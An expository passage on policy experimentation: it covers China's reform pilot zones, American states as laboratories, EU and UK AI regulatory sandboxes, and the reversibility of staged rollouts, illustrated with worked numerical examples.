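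Since 2010, China's central government has set the reform tasks and local governments have applied to carry them out. Each application needs the province's support and then passes several rounds of review by ministries and a Party leadership group. If a plan would break an existing law, the national legislature must first suspend the relevant articles. In February 2015, it suspended parts of two land laws for two years in 33 zones. When the exemption was about to run out, the State Council, the country's cabinet, twice asked for another year. The time limit made the government ask for permission again, but the experiment continued past its original end date.

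A zone must also be assessed before continuing into a second year. Local officials write a report on the zone, the province verifies it, and ministries and outside experts evaluate the zone separately. A zone that receives two failing ratings loses its status. Few governments set such a definite penalty for a trial site, but the penalty also gives local officials a reason to write flattering reports.

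Between 2010 and 2019 the zones launched 226 projects, and 144 of them (64%) directly affected national or provincial legislation. The government therefore used the results, though not necessarily well. The adoption rate could be high because the plans were good or because nearly everything passes the test. Wang and Yang's evidence that local money and ambition helped policies go national is a reason to suspect that the test is partly responsible. The zones also volunteer, so the procedure does little to reduce selection bias. Liu and Huang think formal rules have left room for local invention, because local governments still write the detailed plans. They base this on documents and fieldwork at six sites, and it may not hold outside the rural zones.

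### American states as laboratories

In a federal country, states can try policies without waiting for the national government to organise a trial. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a "courageous" state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country". Massachusetts, for example, began requiring most residents to have health insurance in 2007, and Congress drew on its approach for the national health care law of 2010.

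Cai and Treisman doubt that decentralisation produces more experiments. Central governments can also vary policy by region, and a state that experiments bears the whole risk while others can copy the result without taking any. In an invented example, one of three districts tries a policy with a 30% chance of success. Success is worth 10 a year for two years. If the policy fails, the district loses 10 in the first year and drops it. If it succeeds, the other two districts copy it in the second year. The middle column gives the average results, and the last column shows what changes if the loss is 20.

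| | Failure costs 10 | Failure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| District that tries the policy | −1 | −8 |
| Each of the other two | +3 | +3 |
| All three together | +5 | −2 |

No district would try the policy on its own in either case, although in the first case the country would gain from a trial. A candidate for national office could win the votes of two districts by promising to try the policy in the third. The trial would help the country in the first case, but the promise would win votes just as easily in the second, where a trial does more harm than good. Cai and Treisman therefore conclude that decentralised democracies usually experiment too little and centralised ones too much.

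Their model assumes that voters within a district all want the same thing and that local governments know no more about local conditions than the central government does. Still, the second case is a real danger for the invented town, because voters in the rest of the country would learn from its three years under the scheme while bearing almost none of the risk. They therefore have reason to approve a trial that is bad for the country as a whole.

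Steven Callander and Bård Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, find that states may also choose the wrong experiments. In their model, states want somewhat different policies, and each would like the others to share the work of experimenting. A state can discourage free-riding by choosing a policy that suits its neighbours badly, which leaves them less to copy but also teaches them little. Cai and Treisman expect nearly the opposite mistake, with every district trying the same promising policy, because the districts in their model choose from a common list and cannot tailor a policy to discourage copying. Which mistake is more likely probably depends on how much the states' wishes differ.

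Callander and Harstad suggest letting states experiment first and having the central government later impose one policy on all of them. This gives each state a reason to try something the others could accept, in the hope that its own version will be chosen. China's procedure is somewhat similar, and its experience suggests that competitors can also spend money to make their own policy look good, a drawback the model leaves out.

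### Sandboxes in Europe and Britain

Regulatory sandboxes are the main official trials of AI in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, each test must have an agreed plan and a time limit. The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2026.

Most EU governments were far from ready to run AI sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025. It took in 12 high-risk systems, and that December the Spanish authority published guidance based on the experience. The 27 member states still had only one operational sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The EU has since moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 and allowed its AI Office to open a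 sandbox for the whole union, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

Participation is voluntary, and Marcelin warns that firms may pick the country with the least demanding sandbox. Lenient regulators would then see more products than strict ones, so comparing their success rates would be a poor way to judge either set of rules. EU sandboxes also mainly test whether a product complies with the AI Act, rather than whether the Act's rules are good.

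The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) describes powers to suspend or change laws temporarily so that approved firms can test products on the live market. The government plans to seek these powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill. Officials could pause or stop a test if risks emerged. If the results were good, ministers could propose making the change permanent across the country. The AI Growth Lab would use these powers for AI products that fall under several regulators.

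So far, Britain has only an advisory version of the Lab. The government announced it on 8 June 2026 and chose legal services as the first sector (UK government, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*). Four regulators help firms understand the existing rules, which stay the same. In September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) still described the stronger powers as a future benefit to businesses.

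The British plan sets time limits in advance and gives officials a way to stop a trial. Honduras had neither when it faced Próspera's investors. But the plan does not specify what results would trigger a stop, and it moves straight from a few approved firms to a change in national law. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the government as wanting successful tests to lead to a "swift rollout of reforms". That may be good enough for a delivery robot, but a scheme like the town's would need stages in between, because its largest effects would appear only as coverage rose.

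### Whether a country can still turn back

Critics of gradual expansion say it only seems cautious. Every stage adds people who depend on the scheme, such as the staff who run the register, the firm that maintains the software and parents who have arranged their lives around paid care. By the time evidence of failure is clear, these people may be too numerous or too well organised for any government to defy.

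Early winners can also block the next stage. In *Winners Take All*, Joel Hellman (1998) found that reforms in post-communist countries often stalled because some people profited from the half-reformed economy. Managers who could buy goods at low state prices and sell them at market prices wanted neither a return to the old system nor full market reform. The coaching scheme for nurses would give its members a similar reason to oppose expansion, since they gain most while few others have coaching. Members of the care credits scheme would press for expansion because they gain more as others join. A government can therefore partly predict whether members will support or resist expansion by working out how their benefits change with coverage.

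Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland (1995) make the opposite case in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*. They argue that a first step is easier to reverse than a full reform, and that voters who know this are more willing to let a reform begin.

The earlier figures can be used to weigh the two views. Spread over 20 years, a good scheme benefits the country by 5 a year and a bad one harms it by 10 a year, and these effects are assumed to grow in proportion to coverage. The five-year rollout delays some of a good scheme's benefits, a loss of 10. Since the scheme has passed its trial and has an 87.5% chance of being good, the average loss is 8.75. If the scheme is bad and the country stops it after two years, the total loss is 2 + 4 = 6, instead of 200 over 20 years at full coverage. Because the chance of a bad scheme is 12.5%, this reduces the loss by 24.25 on average. If the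 country never manages to stop it, the slower start reduces the loss by only 20, or 2.5 on average.

On these figures, staging is worthwhile if the country has at least about a 29% chance of stopping a bad scheme after two years. The critics are right that staging can be a waste when reversal is impossible, but they have to show that reversal is very unlikely, not merely difficult. The comparison assumes that a bad scheme adopted everywhere at once would never end. If the country could repeal that scheme too, it would need a higher chance of stopping the staged one to justify the delay.

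The timetable can improve the country's chances. In the example, 60% of the population lives under the scheme by the third year, and by then a majority of regions support its staff and contractors. Parliament could require a new vote before the third group of regions joins, and expansion would stop if the vote failed. It could also avoid signing any contract with the software company that extends past that date.
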